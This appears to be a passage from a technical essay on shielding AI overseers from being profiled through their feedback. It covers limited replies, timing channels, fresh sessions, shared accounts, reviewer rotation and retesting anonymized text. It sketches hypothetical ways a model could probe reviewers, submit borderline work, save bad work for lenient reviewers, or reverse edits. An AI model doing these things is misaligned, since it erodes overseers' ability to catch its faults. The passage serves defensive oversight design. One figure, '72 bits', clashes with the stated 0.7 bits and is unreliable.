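Suppose a model starts with even odds that its reviewer is strict or lenient. Of 100 pieces of work, 75 are clearly good and 15 clearly bad. Both kinds of reviewer treat those 90 the same way, so the decisions on them provide no information about the reviewer. A lenient reviewer approves 70% of the ten borderline pieces and a strict one 30%. Each borderline decision provides 0.12 bits about the reviewer on its own. All ten together provide about 0.7 bits, rather than 1.2, because their information overlaps. The 100 decisions contain 72 bits in total.

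Even this little information lets the model tell which kind of reviewer it has about 90% of the time after 100 decisions. A model that chooses what to submit could reach the same accuracy after ten decisions by sending only borderline work. Limiting the reply therefore works best when someone else decides what goes to review, or mixes in work from other sources.

Short replies also don't stop a model from learning about its overseers by trial and error. It can tell a 70% success rate from a 50% one using only the approve/reject decisions on 62 requests. These decisions don't reveal an overseer's home town, politics or prose style, but they show exactly which faulty work the overseer approved. Sending back only the total number approved would hide most of this, though the model then couldn't tell which pieces need fixing.

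Developers also have to check what other information reaches the model with the reply. If the model can see which hour of an eight-hour working day each decision came in, the time could carry up to three more bits of information, and a reviewer's working hours can reveal their time zone. Releasing all the decisions at a fixed time each day removes this timing information.

Fixed comments weaken oversight because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. A reviewer with only eight to choose from may have no way to say that a chart uses last year's data, so they pick "check the figures" and the model changes something else. One compromise is a form with fields for the fault's location, its type and the change required, plus a short free-text box whose contents an editing model rewrites.

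### Fresh sessions, shared accounts and rotation

These measures leave each message as it is and limit how many messages a system can connect to one person.

**Fresh sessions** delete the conversation after each task. If the model gathered evidence at the same rate as the assessing chatbot, a limit of five rounds per session would hold the correlation between its estimate and a personality trait to about 0.27, however many sessions the overseer had. The limit fails if the system keeps notes, can read old files or later trains on the transcripts. The overseer also has to explain the project each time, and the model may repeat a mistake that somebody corrected in an earlier session. Unless people keep their own record across sessions, they will miss problems that show up only over several weeks.

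**Shared accounts** remove the name and email address that would let a model identify its overseer in zero rounds. If 16 people share an account equally and the model can't tell them apart, only ten of every 160 rounds come from any one person. But the model may be able to tell them apart by writing style, so their messages need rewriting as well. The organisation also loses track of who approved what unless it keeps a log that the model can't read.

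**Rotating overseers** gives a model less evidence about each person. An ordinary assistant would need 1,040 rounds to reach r = 0.7, or about ten weeks at 20 messages a day. If 16 overseers took turns, it would need more than three years to collect 1,040 rounds from each. Rotation doesn't slow a system that is learning what works on people in general, and may give it a better sample. It also brings in reviewers who are new to a project and miss errors that a regular reviewer would catch.

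A system that can see the rota might also save its worst work for the most lenient reviewer. If one permanent overseer is picked at random from 16 people, the system has a 1 in 16 chance of getting that reviewer, but with rotation it always gets them eventually. Assigning reviewers at random after the system has submitted its work would prevent it from waiting for them.

### Testing again after treatment

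None of these measures should be trusted until testers have repeated the inference tests on the treated text. For this they need the original and treated versions of every message, and overseers whose traits they know from a source other than the text. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes the basic comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions about both versions. Testers should report the base rate beside both scores and count refusals separately.

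The tester should be the strongest model available. When a weak model fails, the clue may be gone, or the model may not have understood it. For example, a model that has never learned about the left shark can't place the writer in Glendale, even if the comment still mentions it. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B clearly underestimated how much their edited texts still revealed. Most published results on editing used GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the tester, and today's models are much stronger.

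The tester should also come from a different developer than the editor. After five passes, GPT-4 rated its own edits about four points safer than other strong models did, apparently because it had removed the clues it would have used itself. Transcripts last, so text that this year's best model can't infer traits from should be retested when a better model comes out.

A wrong guess can be as informative as a right one, because anyone who knows how the text was edited can reverse it. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in medical case descriptions, so that "he" became "she" and "wife" became "husband". GPT-4o mini then gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 0.25, and by the usual scores this edit protected people better than any other they tried. When they told the model about the swap, the probability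 rose to 0.77. A system that reads an overseer's messages for months might infer such a rule by itself, so testers should repeat the test with the editing rule in the prompt.

The choice of tester can also change which treatment looks better. Duong and colleagues made 504 comparisons between edited texts with different models as testers, and the conclusion changed in 124 of them. In nearly all of these, a difference became or stopped being statistically clear, and only five reversed direction. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the strongest model gets none of 30 treated messages right, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

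The treated messages also have to work as feedback. Testers can take review comments about known faults, give the model either the original or the treated version, and count how many faults it fixes. Detecting a drop in the share of faults fixed from 90% to 80% takes about 200 comments in each version.
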